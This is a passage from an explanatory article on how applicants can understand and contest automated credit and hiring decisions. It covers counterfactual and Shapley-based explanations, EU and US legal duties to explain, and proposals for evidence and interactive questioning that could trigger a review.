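The applicant can use the statement about debt to work out how to qualify next time, and the statement about the address as grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote point out that recourse requires facts people can change, while grounds for a complaint tend to be facts they cannot easily change, such as race, sex or age. One counterfactual therefore rarely serves both purposes.

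The lender and the applicant both gain if the applicant pays off the debt and becomes a good customer, but the lender may face a claim if learning about the role of the address leads the applicant to discover discrimination. The lender can truthfully cite the debt and leave out the address. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call this selective use of true explanations "explanation hacking".

Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and they ask only whether counterfactuals can trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a more negative conclusion, partly because they ask whether explanations can justify a reversal.

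### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and are "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

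In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). The ruling leaves lenders that buy their scores little room to argue that the agency only calculates a number, that the lender decides, and that these articles therefore do not apply.

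Another case settled what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The Vienna court that heard her complaint found clear signs that this information was false. It showed CK to have very good credit, while the actual profiling had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

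In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company cannot just send a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

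The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both clear and faithful. A plausible account of how lenders usually assess people would not describe what this company "actually applied". The explanation must also cover the result in the person's own case, not just the general mechanism. Some national courts had accepted less. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weights it used across all cases. In the loan example, such a list would include postcode for every applicant, even those with low debt, whose postcode made no difference.

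It is harder to check whether an explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether the information was accurate. A short explanation in plain language does not allow such a test. According to MLex's summary, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that claims the information is a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. In disputed cases, the authority or court may be the only outsider able to compare the explanation with the calculation.

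The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, sets a lower threshold for requesting an explanation. Under Article 18(8)(a), a consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever the lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the decision. This includes the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The article does not explicitly require the explanation to be accurate, but Górski expects the similar wording of the GDPR to guide its interpretation. The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant who learned that an address in P had raised their score could ask which of these the address counted as.

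Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including hiring systems. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law provides it, so Górski concludes that it does not extend to credit scoring. Under this wording, an employer could describe at length how it uses a model but say little about why the model gave a particular candidate a low score.

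Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that dates the amendment does not address stay the same. Article 86 therefore appears to apply already. But the postponed chapter includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so people may find the right hard to enforce before December 2027.

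### What US law requires

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a refusal notice must state the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The reasons must therefore be faithful to the decision, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

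In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued guidance that the duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It withdrew this and much of its other guidance in 2025. The statute and the official interpretation did not change, so lenders that use a black box must still give accurate reasons.

A 2026 rule made a more substantial change by removing the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule kept the refusal notices and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected trait. Congress had required the notices partly because it expected lenders who must explain their decisions to be less likely to discriminate. An applicant who learns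 from a notice that an address in P counted against them now has a weaker claim under Regulation B. They would need to show that the lender treated them differently because of a protected trait such as ethnicity, and the postcode alone does not prove that.

| Law | Decisions covered | Must the explanation be clear? | Must it be faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Yes | Yes, under the 2025 ruling |
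| Consumer credit directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Yes | Not explicitly, but courts may interpret it like the GDPR |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on listed high-risk systems, if no other EU law gives the right | Yes | Not explicitly |
| US Regulation B | Credit refusals and some other unfavourable credit decisions | It must name the main factors, but not how or why they counted | Yes, for the factors it names |

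### How one bank's method chooses the reasons

To comply with Regulation B, a lender still has to decide which reasons for a refusal are the principal ones. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for doing this, which the bank later applied to patent. The method combines related inputs into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to calculate how much each factor contributes to the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice names the factors that contribute most.

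Shanklin and colleagues used their framework for comparing measures of faithfulness to examine whether the law and the purpose of the notices justify each part of the bank's method. They found good grounds for choosing a reference close to the approval threshold, since the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. One example in the official interpretation uses such a reference. The bank's method also allows this, but its published illustration uses a stronger profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile for every input.

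They found no adequate justification for how the method treats joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the applicant's default risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
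|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit incorrectly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

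The same problem has more troubling results in the loan example. For an applicant in P with high debt and short job tenure, the Shapley values rank debt first, tenure second and postcode third, so a notice with two reasons would name debt and tenure. But moving out of P would lower the score by 0.35, while staying longer in the job would lower it by 0.30. The method ranks the postcode last because it splits the joint effect between postcode and debt. A lender could therefore follow the method honestly and still not tell this applicant that the postcode mattered.

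Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, improving one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would show no effect for either factor. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement, but they want lenders to explain why dividing a joint effect should determine which reasons an applicant sees. The regulation does not explain this.

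### Why a nearby error does not prove the refusal wrong

Even if a notice includes every important factor, the applicant may not be able to show that the refusal was a mistake. People often hope to do this by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example based on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382, although asking for 38 more should not make anyone a better risk. LIME showed the same oddity by giving the loan amount a positive weight.

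If common sense is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the wrong one might be the imaginary approval. The researchers also chose an extreme case. They let the tree grow without limit, and it was right about only 68% of test cases. Since 70% of the applicants in the dataset were good risks, approving everyone would have been about as accurate. They then selected the refusal that the smallest change would reverse. The example shows that such conflicts can occur, but it doesn't show how often.

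Freiesleben and colleagues prove their general point with a simple invented model. Suppose a single number x, between 0 and 1, describes each applicant and is also the true probability that the applicant will repay. The lender wants to accept everyone above 0.5, but its model estimates the probability as

2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

| x (true probability) | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
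|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Accept |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.76 | 0.48 | Accept | Refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 could rightly argue that they should receive the same decision as the similar counterfactual at 0.26, but the lender should refuse both. The applicant at 0.76 could make the same argument about the counterfactual at 0.74 and would deserve the loan. A counterfactual shows that the model gives similar people different decisions, but it doesn't show which decision is wrong.

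LIME provides even weaker evidence. Around 0.60, its line slopes downwards, so a better applicant appears to have a lower chance of repaying. The slope accurately describes the model and reveals a fault in its estimates, but the model still makes the right decision about everyone between 0.51 and 0.69.

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model's decision almost always stays the same. An anchor might show that the model refuses nearly everyone with a low account balance and a long loan. An applicant could object that people with good savings should get such loans. If the objection is right, the model is wrong about some similar people, but not necessarily about this applicant.

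These results also hold only if the applicant's common sense is correct, because the applicant learns nothing about a decision from its conflict with a mistaken rule. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Very high earners may have irregular incomes and be worse risks than people who earn less.

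The argument concerns whether the lender judged the applicant correctly by its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside moral objections to those standards, for which a counterfactual can be much stronger evidence. Huang and Grote argue that if an applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that may be enough to demand a review. The applicant does not have to prove that they would have done the job well. Besides a counterfactual, Behm would have had to show that his illness lowered his test result and was irrelevant to the work.

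### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that a lender should accept by its own standards: errors in the applicant's data, relevant facts that the model did not use, and disagreement among equally good models.

Data errors are the most straightforward case. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. The bank could more simply show Aisha her record, correct it and run the model again. If the corrected data lead to an approval, the bank cannot defend the refusal without questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to try a limited number of alternative inputs, so that they know which errors are worth disputing.

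An applicant may also have relevant information that the model did not use. A student whose work a detector flags as cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. Vegan diets are usually linked to fatigue through too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much. The model may therefore be wrong about him even if it is right about most vegans.

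Freiesleben and colleagues use decision theory to argue that free additional evidence cannot make decisions worse on average if the lender uses it as well as possible. But the lender has no model that includes the new fact, so a member of staff must judge how much it matters. This favours applicants who argue well, and staff may weigh the evidence badly. The argument is still a good reason to let applicants submit more information, particularly when the model is inaccurate or uncertain about them.

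Disagreement among models gives a measurable estimate of that uncertainty. Suppose the lender's process could have produced any of 100 equally good models, of which 30 would accept the applicant and 70 would refuse. If the correct decision is to accept, 70 models are wrong, and if it is to refuse, 30 are wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about this applicant is therefore at least 30%:

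chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that accept, share that refuse)

The formula assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw the comparison models at random and without regard to the applicant, which would prevent either side from choosing models that support its case.

They treat such disagreement as enough for a successful challenge, but it seems better suited to triggering a review. The lender in this example could reply that most of the models support the refusal, and the formula does not show which models are right. If all 100 models refused, the formula would put the minimum chance of error at zero, even if they had all learned the same mistake.

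Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR plausibly already entitles people to all this evidence. The case is strongest for data errors, because the Court of Justice holds that people must be able to check that an organisation's data about them are correct. The right to express a point of view fits with letting people submit facts that the decision neglected. The claim that lenders must disclose disagreement among models is more speculative, because it treats uncertainty as part of the "meaningful information" about a decision. Such disclosure would also require lenders to train several models that all meet the same legal standards. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender cannot give people what they need to contest a decision, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

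### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote agree that one counterfactual is seldom enough, but they want to improve the method rather than abandon it. In one of their examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had had another year of experience, and also if he had been white. Software that looks for the smallest change might mention only the experience. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race however the software measures the size of a change.

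A company could not easily supply every relevant counterfactual in advance. A model might reject a non-white woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. Testing the two traits separately would miss this. With n yes-or-no traits, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is 7 for three traits and 1,023 for ten.

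Huang and Grote therefore propose that applicants choose a limited number of questions to ask the model. The applicant in P with high debt and a long-held job would need to ask only one, about the postcode. This would make explanation hacking harder, because the lender would no longer decide which true statements the applicant sees. It would also let people use what they know about themselves, as Behm could have done with reports from his earlier jobs.

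The number of questions has to be limited because people could use the answers to copy the model or infer private information about others. Applicants may also not know what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not realise which of their habits matters to a doctor. Huang and Grote adopt Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers who know the law, the subject and the model. Case workers would be expensive. People who learn how a model works can also game it, and the already privileged are best placed to do so. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

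### Justification in place of explanation

Górski proposes a different remedy, giving consumers a justification instead of a technical explanation. Like Zerilli and colleagues, he draws a comparison with judges, who must set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them. A judge who consults an expert cannot justify a ruling merely by stating that the expert reached that conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank that uses a credit score should meet the same standard.

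European guidelines on automated decisions ask organisations to state which categories of data they use and why these are pertinent, how they build a profile of a person and why it is relevant, and how they use the profile in the decision. Górski says that laypeople gain little from formulas and weights. In his research on tax law, lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally work with.

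A list of attributions does not justify a refusal. It can show that the postcode contributed 0.175 to a score, but not that a lender should count it. If lenders had to say why each type of data is relevant, they would have to defend using the postcode, and no attribution method provides that defence.

But a justification can hide what happened. Górski accepts that the model's inner workings may remain closed, so a lender could write a sensible argument about high debt when the applicant's address was the deciding factor. In the court-ruling experiment, people who received explanations were less inclined to appeal, so a persuasive but incomplete justification could discourage someone with a good case. The comparison with judges is incomplete, because a higher court can examine a judge's reasons and reverse a ruling they do not support. A refused borrower has no comparable protection unless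 the lender must name the factors its model actually used and someone with access to the model can check them.
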